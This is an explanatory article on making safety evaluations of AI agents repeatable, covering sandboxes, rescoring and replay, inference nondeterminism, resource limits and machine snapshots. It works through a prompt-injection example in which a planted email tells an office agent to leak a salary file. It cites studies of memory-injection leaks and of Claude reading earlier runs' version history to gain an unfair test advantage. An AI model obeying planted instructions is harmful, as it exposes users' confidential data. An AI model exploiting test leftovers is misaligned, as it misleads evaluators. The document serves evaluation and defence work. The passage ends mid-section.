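# Snapshots, Rollback and Replay in Safety Evaluations of AI Agents

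## What it means to repeat an agent evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools over many steps. It reads a file, runs a command or sends a message, then chooses its next step based on the result. A safety evaluation puts such an agent in a computer environment, gives it a task, and scores what it does. Model developers and government institutes run these tests before a model's public release to find out whether it will do something harmful.

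Agent evaluations are hard to repeat because the model, the machine and any outside services all vary, so a second run often goes differently. The machine state that would explain why the agent acted as it did has usually been lost by the time someone asks. Engineers have long handled similar problems in ordinary software by saving, restoring, recording and replaying the state of a machine. These methods partly apply to agents, and how much they help depends on what a tester means by repeating a result.

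### The parts of an evaluation

Every result comes from four parts. The model produces text, including requests to call tools. The scaffold, often called a harness, is the program that passes messages to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The environment is everything the agent can observe or change: files, running programs, services, accounts and simulated users. The scorer is the code, model or person that decides whether a run passed, failed or was unsafe.

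Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also distinguishes a run's trajectory (the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results) from its outcome (the final state of the environment). If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

All four parts affect the score, so it does not measure the model alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for each pairing of model and scaffold. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, treat this as an identification problem, because a gap between two models' scores may come from the scaffold or the environment. The effect can be very large. Anthropic reports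 in its guide that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computations. The scorer had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", some tasks were ambiguous, and others had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After fixes and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

### One run, from start to score

Suppose a user asks an office agent with access to a mailbox and a cloud drive to sort the day's mail into folders. One message, from an outside sender, contains a planted instruction to forward a confidential salary file to an address outside the company. If the agent forwards the file, the run counts as unsafe. Security researchers call it a prompt injection when someone hides instructions in data that an agent will read while doing legitimate work.

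The example follows the design of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates workplaces with an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. *AgentCanary* (2026) includes a similar example, in which the user wants a summary of an email about a holiday and the attacker wants banking data.

A run begins when the testing software creates a fresh environment and fills it with the prepared emails and files. The scaffold sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps to list the inbox. The scaffold executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model for the next step. These steps repeat, and at some point the agent opens the planted message. The attacker's text is then in the same conversation as the user's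 request, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The run ends when the agent reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on messages, time or cost.

AgentDojo then scores the run with short functions that check whether the state of the environment shows that the attacker's goal was met. It avoids using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. Scoring code can also miss a successful attack. For example, a function that checked only the final contents of the sent folder would pass an agent that forwarded the salary file and then deleted the sent copy.

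### Where the run takes place

An agent that can run commands can do damage, so testers keep it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop its actions from affecting anything outside. Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. A container is an isolated set of programs and files that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine is a software-emulated computer with its own operating system.

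*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a trade-off between isolation and startup speed. Code in a container calls the host's kernel directly, so its isolation depends on that kernel. A virtual machine gives the code a separate kernel behind a hardware-supported boundary, but typically takes seconds to start. The paper's system, which Amazon uses to run customers' code, produces stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs that start application code in under 125 milliseconds and use less than 5 MB of extra memory each. At that speed, it is practical to give each of several hundred mailbox runs its own machine.

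The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, maintains an open-source evaluation framework called Inspect. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* offers containers as the easy starting point and virtual machines for high-risk tests. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in when the model requests them. A copy of the sandbox would therefore contain the mailbox but not the conversation that led the agent to act on it. Inspect can save both, though UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* warns that running programs and open connections are lost. According to UK AISI's *Tutorial*, however, off-the-shelf coding agents such as Claude Code run inside the sandbox with their scaffolds.

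Testers start a container or virtual machine from an image, a stored set of files. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* notes that an image's name, or tag, such as "python:3.12-bookworm", can point to different contents after the publisher updates it, whereas a digest, a hash of the image, identifies its exact contents.

Each run also needs a clean start. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier runs. In the mailbox test, a sent folder left over from an earlier run could make it look to the next agent as if it had already forwarded the file itself.

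### Four ways to repeat a result

Suppose a tester reports that the office agent forwarded the salary file, and a colleague asks to see the result repeated. The colleague could mean any of four things.

*Rescoring* means scoring the same trajectory again. A scorer goes over the stored messages and tool calls, so it cannot recover anything the log left out. A stricter scorer might catch something the first one missed, such as the deleted copy of an email in the sent folder. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command that rescores a saved log with the original scorer or a replacement, and by default keeps the old scores beside the new. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a benchmark built from building-sensor data, calls this trajectory rescoring and defines it as scoring without running the model again. If the scorer is a fixed program, repeating it should give an identical result.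 A language model or a person may judge the same trajectory differently the second time, and rescoring measures that disagreement.

*Replay* means re-executing the recorded run. The tester restores the starting environment, feeds in the model's recorded outputs and any recorded outside inputs, and lets the tool calls execute again, so that the mailbox passes through the same states in the same order. Here too the model makes no new choices. The tester can then inspect details that nobody thought to log, such as which other files were open when the agent attached the salary file.

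Kim and Lee also apply the word to rebuilding a benchmark's tasks and reference answers from the source data. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, uses it for any repeated execution under a stated configuration, including runs where a live model chooses its steps afresh but the tool responses are frozen. Khatchadourian warns that a fixed list of responses is not enough for such runs, because the agent may make a call the list does not cover.

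*Rerunning* means starting new runs from the same state. The tester restores the mailbox, and the agent makes every decision again. Doing this many times shows how often the agent forwards the file. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) reports a similar test. An attacker gets a forwarding instruction into an agent's long-term memory, and the user later asks the agent to send a routine status email. In 20 fresh runs per model, GPT-5.4 leaked data to the attacker 20 times, Claude Haiku 4.5 six times and GPT-5.6 Sol five times. A single run of Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would most likely have shown no leak.

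The same experiment shows that testers who say runs began in "the same state" need to specify the exact starting point. Each run included the earlier session in which the agent wrote its own memory, and these notes differed between runs. Across Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 of the 17 runs with an unqualified forwarding instruction in memory leaked, and none of the other 23 did. If the testers had started every run from one saved memory, they would have measured a different rate, possibly zero.

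Repeating an evaluation also requires deciding what has to match, because runs can reach the same decision through different steps. Khatchadourian had agents handle faulty financial records, with three runs per case for the hosted models. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On one record with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in quarantine, but only one called the tool for alerting a human. Two office agents that both leave the salary file unchanged may likewise differ in whether they opened it.

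Rescoring the record of a run usually gives more consistent results than rerunning the agent. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which grades the process recorded in agents' logs, two scores of the same record by the same judge differed less on average than scores from two runs of the same agent on eight of ten measures. On the other two they differed slightly more, so some of the apparent variation between runs may come from the judge rather than the agent. The benchmark does not test safety, and the results could differ where the scorer only has to check whether a file was exfiltrated.

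*Independent reproduction* means measuring the rate again in an environment that someone else has built. Another team works only from a description of the test and writes its own emails, mail tools and planted instruction. The team is testing whether the reported tendency to forward confidential files appears outside the original mailbox, and should not expect matching trajectories. If the rates disagree, the cause could be the wording of the emails, the scaffold or the scorer, and finding it takes further work. Agreement is stronger evidence about the agent than any number of reruns in the original mailbox, because reruns share that mailbox's flaws.

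| Operation | Held fixed | Free to vary | Question it answers for the mailbox test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | The stored trajectory | The scorer, or its judgment | Did this run really count as unsafe? |
| Replay | Starting state, recorded model outputs and outside inputs | Nothing, if the recording is complete | What exactly happened when the agent forwarded the file? |
| Rerunning | Model, scaffold, task and starting state | The agent's choices and everything that follows from them | How often does the agent forward the file here? |
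| Independent reproduction | The model and the written description of the test | Emails, tools, environment code and usually the scaffold | Does the agent forward files in other mailboxes of this kind? |

The usual scientific terms don't make clear which of these someone means. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results others have checked. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* uses "reproducibility" when an independent group gets the same result with the original authors' materials, and "replicability" when the group develops its own. Until 2020, ACM used the two words the opposite way, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. Under the current definitions, an outside team that gets the same result by rerunning the mailbox test from the published image has reproduced it, and a team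 that gets the same result with a new mailbox it built has replicated it.

### Why safety results need it more

Ordinary benchmarks have the same problems. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at the setting meant to remove random choice from a model's output. Microsoft (2026) reports getting different results even with the model, scaffold, prompt and workspace fixed. This variation is a nuisance for leaderboards, but averaging over many tasks removes much of it.

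Safety tests are often meant to catch rare behavior, which averages hide. Suppose the office agent forwards the file in one run out of 200. A set of 20 reruns would show no leak about 90% of the time, but a company that ran the agent on a thousand such mailboxes would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding a leak. These figures assume that runs are independent and the leak rate is constant. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that this assumption is harder to justify for agents, because each step affects the next and an early difference can change the whole path.

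When a failure is rare, a single run may also be the only evidence of it. If the agent leaks once in 200 runs, the developer will want to know whether it obeyed the attacker, mistook the outside address for a colleague's or ran into a faulty mail tool. Another 200 runs might not produce a second case. The agent's final message is unlikely to explain the leak, and *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that harm can occur during a run whose closing text looks safe. Of 216 failed runs on Kim and Lee's benchmark, 123 had passed the check on the final answer, and linked records of the runs exposed further failures in 202. But records are easy to lose. Khatchadourian could not check whether the financial agents' statements matched their evidence, because the software had rewritten some logs and left the tool outputs blank.

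A developer that reports no leaks in 500 mailbox runs may cite the figure in support of releasing the model, and outsiders have reason to check it. From the number alone, they cannot tell whether the agent read the planted instruction and ignored it or crashed before opening the message. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with ordinary tasks. Two systems both failed on 28 prompts, and the records did not show whether the tasks were hard or prerequisites were missing. The paper's remedy includes giving every run an identifier that links the prompt, output, trace, score and system configuration.

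*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes the stricter rule that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. By that standard, 500 clean runs with no record of which emails the agent opened would support very little.

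## Why two runs from the same starting point differ

Suppose a tester saves the mailbox test just before the agent reads its first email, then starts two runs from that copy. Both runs have the same emails, files, tools and instructions, yet the agent forwards the salary file in only one. The difference can come from the model, which usually runs on a server outside the saved machine. It can also come from the machine itself, where programs depend on the time, random numbers and how much memory they get.

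### Random choice in the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors tokens with high scores. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature.

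Suppose the office agent has just read the planted instruction and only two next tokens are plausible. One begins a warning to the user and has a score of 2, while the other begins a call to the forwarding tool and has a score of 1. At temperature 1, the agent starts to forward the file in 27% of runs. At temperature 0.5, it does so in 12%. At temperature 0, the server always takes the token with the highest score, so the agent never forwards the file.

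Testers often set the temperature to 0 to make a run repeatable. This can be misleading in a safety test, because a tester could see no leaks at temperature 0 from an agent that leaks in about a quarter of runs at temperature 1. The setting makes more sense for debugging, where an engineer wants to see the same run twice, although most servers don't guarantee identical runs even at temperature 0.

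### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example with the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. Adding the first two and then the third gives 0, because the first sum is rounded to 10²⁰. Adding the last two and then the first gives 0.1.

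A model's scores come from very long sums, and the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together, in a batch, because a graphics processor (GPU) would otherwise sit partly idle. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a sum of four numbers on a GPU with two processing units. If there is only one request, the units split the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each unit takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can round differently, and the person who sent the request cannot tell which one the server computed.

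Thinking Machines Lab concluded that a server given exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs, and that users see variation because the set of requests keeps changing. Many engineers had attributed the variation to processing units finishing in an unpredictable order, which changes the order in which their numbers are added. The lab argued that this rarely matters for running a language model. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

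That conclusion doesn't hold for every server. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent one prompt to a server that had an H100 GPU and was handling no other requests. Its outputs still differed between runs until the researchers switched off the default code for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones.

Rounding differences are tiny and usually don't affect the output, but they can when two tokens have almost the same score. In one case that Qi and colleagues traced, a score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, a different token ranked first, and the rest of the text diverged.

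Thinking Machines Lab measured how common this is by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

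An agent's tool calls can change in the same way. Of 188 function-calling queries that Qi and colleagues tested, two produced a different call when only the other requests in the batch changed. If each call in a 50-call run independently had that roughly 1% chance of changing, about 41% of runs would contain at least one changed call. This estimate is rough, since two cases are a small sample and some changed calls would do the same job. Each changed call also alters the text the model reads at the next step, so the differences can build up.

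### Batch-invariant inference

One solution is batch-invariant inference, in which the server adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab replaced the code for the three kinds of operation in which the order of a sum can vary. With the new code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The fixed order makes the server slower because the fastest way to divide up a sum depends on the size of the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with standard code and 55 seconds with batch-invariant code. An improved attention routine brought that down to 42 seconds.

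Developers of open-source serving software soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used serving program, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *Batch Invariance*, in vLLM's documentation, describes a similar mode for vLLM, another serving program. The vLLM mode is in beta, but its developers have tested it on large open models including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

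Later measurements found larger slowdowns. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needs determinism can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch must then use the slower code. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. These studies used different models and workloads, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they help explain why providers don't use the method by default.

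Several 2026 systems try to get the same guarantee for less:

- *LLM-42* generates text with the fast code, checks it against a fixed order of addition, and redoes any tokens that differ.
- CoRun processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch with dummy requests to the same size. Zhao and colleagues report 15% to 324% higher throughput than with batch-invariant code.
- BlockLock keeps the shape of the computation fixed only for requests that need to be repeatable. Qi and colleagues found it more than twice as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode.
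- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, keep most of the speed by fixing only the few values through which the batch affects the server's choice of code. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, while the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

Detent's speed depends on tuning it in advance for the expected traffic, which took 10 to 19 minutes per workload. In the worst case, settings tuned for one kind of traffic made another take 4.17 times as long as it would have with its own settings. Outputs stay the same as long as the settings don't change, so poorly matched settings only make the run slower. At these speeds, a tester who runs an open model has little reason to accept variation from batching.

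Batch invariance also makes it possible to repeat runs above temperature 0. The server draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence. Zhao and colleagues point out that each request needs its own generator, because a generator tied to a place in the batch would give a request different numbers if it moved. LMSYS added a seed for each request to SGLang's deterministic mode. But Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 of their tests in which a neighboring request used a different sampling method. With Detent, all 512 seeded texts in each test at temperature 1 stayed the same when the batch changed.

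A tester could therefore run the mailbox test with 200 different seeds at the temperature users will get, find the one run that leaked, and have the model make the same choices again. Unlike setting the temperature to 0, this keeps the variety that a safety test needs.

The guarantee covers only one setup, because Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in GPU type, software version, number format and the number of GPUs that share the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that GPU type and number can change a model's answers significantly. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, because an early rounding difference can affect many later steps in their long chains of thought. To regenerate the same text, an outside auditor would need the same hardware and software as the original tester, as well as the model and the seed.

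### What a user of a hosted model cannot control

Most of the strongest models are available only through servers run by their developers or by cloud companies. The provider decides which requests share a batch, what hardware runs them and whether to use batch-invariant code, and customers can't check any of this.

Some providers have also withdrawn settings that customers used to control. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error, and customers cannot turn off the reasoning that Claude Opus 5.5 does before it answers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature without returning an error. A tester who requested temperature 0 through that service could therefore report a setting that the model never used.

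Providers that offer a seed make only weak promises about reproducibility. OpenAI told users that outputs would "mostly be identical" if they kept the seed and other settings the same and the server returned the same system fingerprint. The fingerprint is a code that identifies the model's weights and the server's configuration, and OpenAI said the configuration might change a few times a year. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. Cohere warns that updates to a model may invalidate a seed. A user on OpenAI's forum reports, in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that the company has deprecated the seed in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

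A tester of a hosted model can still record the exact model name, the date, the settings and any fingerprint, which may later help explain why results changed. But no setting available to the tester will make the model produce the same output on every run, so the tester has to estimate rates from many runs.

### Differences that come from the machine

Two runs can differ even when the model itself is repeatable. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. In one experiment, they ran three open models at temperature 0 with batch-invariant inference, so that the same input would produce the same output. If everything else had been identical, each agent would have either succeeded at a task all three times or failed all three. Instead, an agent based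 on a Qwen model succeeded in 29.3% of runs but solved only 16.6% of tasks all three times. The other two agents had similar gaps.

Something other than the model's random choices must have differed between the runs. The desktop is a likely source, since these agents work from screenshots, and a screenshot's contents depend on when the software takes it. Once one screenshot differs, even a deterministic model can respond differently.

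The experiment also showed that making a model more repeatable does not always make it more reliable. A model that always takes its top choice also repeats its mistakes. For the Qwen agent, the share of tasks solved in all three runs was higher with random sampling, at 22.2%. The other two agents did better with deterministic inference.

In a second experiment, the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop that did not affect the task. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 showed a smaller drop that could be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5 barely changed. Small differences in what an agent sees can therefore affect its results, though not equally for every model.

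The machine's clock is one source of such differences. Suppose the planted email asks for the salary file before an audit closes on June 12. An agent tested on June 11 may forward the file, while the same agent tested on June 15 may ignore the request because the deadline has passed. The second run counts as safe, although the agent is no better at recognizing an attack.

Programs on the machine also use random seeds. Python, for example, normally picks a new seed each time it starts, and this seed affects the order in which it lists a set of text strings. Suppose a mail tool written in Python finds 40 messages, stores their names in a set and shows the agent the first ten. If the tool starts afresh in each run, the planted message will be among the ten in some runs and not in others. If the tester takes the snapshot while the tool is running, the seed is saved with the rest of the tool's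 memory, so each run starts with the same seed.

Process scheduling, the way an operating system shares the processor among programs, can change the order of events. Suppose one program is still loading the 40 prepared emails when the scaffold starts the agent. In most runs, the loading finishes before the agent lists the inbox. In a few, the agent lists the inbox when only 39 emails have arrived, sorts those and stops. If the missing email is the planted one, the scorer will record that the agent resisted an attack it never saw. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition.

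Timeouts turn small differences in speed into different results. Suppose the scaffold stops any command that takes longer than 30 seconds. A search of the cloud drive for the salary file takes 28 seconds in one run and 31 in the next. In the second run the agent gets an error message instead of the file's location, and it may give up on the attacker's request for that reason alone.

Network latency, the delay before a reply arrives, has a similar effect when the whole run has a time limit. With a limit of ten minutes, an agent that waits five seconds for each model response can take at most 120 steps. If the wait rises to 15 seconds, it can take only 40, so an agent that would have opened the planted email at step 60 runs out of time first. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that pass rates appeared to vary with the time of day, probably because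 responses are slower when traffic is heavy, though Anthropic had not measured this formally. It noted that a model's developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

Parallel runs compete for the machine's processor, memory and disk. A drive search that takes eight seconds by itself could exceed the 30-second limit when 50 copies of the test run on one computer. Parallel requests to a model server also change the batch size, which can change the model's responses. Xin and colleagues gave a Qwen model 1,319 school math problems at temperature 0, sending them eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. On a standard server, the text of the response changed for 790 problems and the final answer for 33. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% despite these changes.

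### How memory limits change a score

The machine's best-measured effect comes from limits on memory and processing power. Software that runs containers usually has two settings for each resource. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the host computer reserves for the container, and the hard limit is the most the container may use. If the container's memory use exceeds the hard limit, the host kills it. For example, if a task's specification calls for 2 GB of memory and the tester sets both values to 2 GB, a brief rise to 2.1 GB ends the run, even if the host has plenty of memory free. With a guarantee of 2 GB and a limit of 6 GB, the container would survive.

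Anthropic ran into this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0 and published its findings in February 2026. Its scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system had used the benchmark's recommended resources as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit. The leaderboard's maintainers used a system that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

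Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 2.1% at three times the specification and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict limits, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

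Extra memory helped in two ways. Up to about three times the specification, it mainly prevented crashes. Success rates changed little, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes could not explain the whole gain. The agents were also solving tasks in ways that the limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

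A task that involves fitting a statistical model shows how this happens. Some AI models begin by installing Python's standard data science packages. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the task. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in tools, which needs much less memory. The resource limits therefore help determine which model looks better, because tight limits favor methods that use few resources, while generous limits also favor agents that make good use of large resources.

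Anthropic found that the effect ran in the same direction in its other models, though the size varied. It had not tested other companies' models rigorously. It also ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, ten times each with up to five times the baseline memory. Scores again rose with memory, but by only 1.54 points between the lowest and highest settings. Anthropic had expected a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources.

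These experiments measured coding ability, but the same thing could happen in safety tests. In a test of whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack, a tight memory limit could make a capable agent look incapable because its preferred tool needed more memory. In the mailbox test, an agent can't send email after its container crashes. If the scoring code counted crashes as safe runs, an error rate of 5.8% would turn about 29 of 500 runs into false evidence of safety.

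Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guarantee and the hard limit separately for each task, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ no more than they would by chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a hard limit of three times the specification a reasonable compromise. Scores at that setting and under strict limits differed by just under 2 points, which is small enough to be due to chance, though the experiment does not rule out a real effect of that size. Anthropic also suggests running tests at several times of day and on several days, and treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with skepticism unless the setups are known to match.

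### Which causes a snapshot removes

Restoring a snapshot gives each run the same files and, if the snapshot includes memory, the same running programs. It doesn't affect the model server or control what happens on the machine after the run resumes. Websites and online software packages can also change between runs because they are outside the snapshot.

| Cause | Does a snapshot remove it? | What else would? |
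|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of tokens | No | A seed for each request, with batch-invariant inference |
| Changing batches on the model server | No | Batch-invariant inference, if the tester controls the server |
| Changes to the model, GPUs or serving software | No | Keeping the whole setup fixed, which a hosted model's user cannot do |
| Clock | Only if the restored machine also keeps its saved time | Setting the same simulated date and time for every run |
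| Random seeds in programs | Only for programs already running when the tester saves their memory | Setting the seeds explicitly |
| Process scheduling | No, though it preserves any setup that has already finished | Checking that setup is complete before the agent starts; replaying a recorded order of events |
| Timeouts | No | Longer limits, or limits on steps instead of seconds; reporting timeouts separately |
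| Network latency | No | Recorded replies; leaving waiting time out of the time limit |
| Load from parallel runs | No | Fewer runs at once, or reserved hardware |
| Memory and processor limits | Partly: a virtual machine's snapshot usually fixes its memory size, but the host sets a container's limits | Specifying and enforcing the same guarantee and hard limit everywhere |

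## Saving and restoring the state of a machine

A tester needs a snapshot of the machine to start 200 mailbox runs from the same point, or to return to the moment before an agent forwarded the salary file. Systems researchers usually call this a checkpoint. Most recent work on checkpoints comes from people who build agents, because an agent that can undo its steps can try several approaches to a task and keep the best one. Safety testers can use the same methods, but they need to know which parts of the machine's state each method leaves out.

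### What a snapshot must hold

Suppose the office agent has sorted 25 of its 40 emails and is about to open the planted one. The state of its machine at that moment has four parts:

- *Files* include the mail database, the documents on the drive and any software the agent has installed.
- *Process memory* is the working data of running programs, such as the mail program's list of messages or an unsaved draft.
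- *Open connections* link programs to files, to each other and to outside services, such as a mail server.
- *Device state* covers the processor and the virtual hardware, including the network card and the display.

AWS's *Working with snapshots* gives a similar list of what snapshots hold for microVMs on Amazon's cloud: the disk, the memory of every running program (including background jobs), and any open network connections. If the scaffold runs outside the machine, the tester also has to save the conversation and pair it with the right snapshot.

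The terminal session is easy to overlook when saving a machine's state. An agent that types commands relies on the folder it last moved to, the variables it has set and the jobs it has left running. This context is held by the shell, the program that reads the commands, which depends on the terminal attached to it. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, had an agent search for solutions to Terminal-Bench tasks by returning to earlier states and trying again. The agent did worse when snapshots saved files and memory but lost the terminal session than when they saved only files, which DAPLab attributes to slower snapshots and the lost session.

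### Why files and memory must match

Suppose the tester takes a snapshot just before the agent opens the planted email. The agent then forwards the salary file. The mail program writes a copy of the message to the sent folder on disk and adds it to the list of sent mail in memory. The tester now wants to go back and try again.

If the tester restores only the files, the sent folder on disk is empty, but the running mail program still lists the forwarded message. An agent that checks its sent mail will see that the file has apparently gone out already. If the tester restores only the memory, the list is empty, but a copy of the message is still on disk. Scoring code that reads the sent folder will then record a leak even if the agent ignores the planted instruction this time.

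*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two mismatches in software tasks and concludes that a system must save and restore files and memory together. The two copies must also come from the same moment. If an email arrives after the system saves the files but before it saves the memory, only the saved memory will include it.

### Four ways to save and restore

The method that uses the fewest computing resources saves only files, without copying them. The system makes the existing files read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top. Later changes go into the new layer, and discarding that layer restores the snapshot. This is called copy-on-write, because the system copies data only when a program changes it. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured snapshot times of at most 22 milliseconds with ZFS, a file system that applies the same idea to small blocks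 of data. But the method saves nothing from memory, so running programs and unsaved work are missing after a restore.

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a widely used Linux tool for saving running programs. It freezes a group of programs, writes out their memory and a record of their open files and connections, and later rebuilds the programs from this data. It doesn't copy the files themselves, so it needs a separate file snapshot. Saving takes longer when there is more memory to save or more saves are running at once. Wu and colleagues found that 16 simultaneous saves of 128 MB each took 1.3 seconds, while 64 saves of 1 GB each took 47 seconds.

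A whole-machine snapshot covers everything in a virtual machine, so nobody has to work out which programs to save. The software that runs the virtual machine pauses it and saves its memory, processor state and device state. *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a system that collects training examples from desktop software, pairs this data with a frozen disk image in each checkpoint. Each restore adds a new writable layer over the image, so many runs can start from one checkpoint without changing it.

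Published restore times for virtual machines are hard to compare because researchers stop timing at different points. Brooker, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, report that Firecracker can restore a microVM in as little as 4 milliseconds. Dong and colleagues measured 425 milliseconds for E2B, a sandbox service built on Firecracker. They stopped timing when the agent inside the restored machine responded, and waiting for that first response took 61% of the measured time.

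A tester can also restore the starting files and then repeat every command the agent has issued. This requires no saved memory, but it takes longer the more commands there are to repeat. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods in two environments for agents that use graphical interfaces. Repeating ten steps took 15.7 seconds in one and 11.3 seconds in the other, while restoring a checkpoint took about 3 seconds in both. Repeated steps may also lead to a different state, for example if a page loads more slowly and a click lands on the wrong button. In the mailbox test, repeating a command that sent an email would send it again.

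OS-Wizard, by Liu and colleagues, combines the last two methods. It restores the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats only the steps after it. After each step, it compares the screen with a screenshot from the original run. If they don't match, it retries the step up to ten times before giving up.

### DeltaBox: saving only what changed

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that search for a solution. A coding agent, for example, might try an edit, run tests and return to an earlier state if they fail. On problems from SWE-bench, each search saved the agent's state about 26 times and restored it about 28 times, so slow snapshots would have added a lot to the running time. An average step changed only 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files, so most of the work of copying everything at each step is unnecessary.

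DeltaBox stores files in copy-on-write layers. Linux's standard layered file system fixes its layers when it starts, so adding a layer means closing open files and restarting the agent's program. In these tests, a restart took between 0.4 and 17 seconds. Dong and colleagues modified the file system so that layers can change while files stay open. Switching to an earlier set of layers takes about 0.2 milliseconds, however far back it is.

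DeltaBox captures the agent's memory with fork, the operation Linux uses to duplicate a running program. The duplicate shares the original's memory, and Linux copies a small block of it only when one of the two programs changes that block. At each snapshot, DeltaBox forks the agent's program and freezes the duplicate. To restore the snapshot, it stops the current program and forks the frozen one. CRIU also writes a backup to disk, because the frozen duplicates take up memory and DeltaBox may have to discard some. Restoring from the backup takes 9.3 milliseconds.

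DeltaBox takes snapshots only between actions, when the agent's program is idle, so that the saved files and memory match. It takes them while the agent is waiting for the model to respond, so saving adds no delay.

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five alternatives on the same recorded searches. CubeSandbox, like E2B, runs agents in virtual machines.

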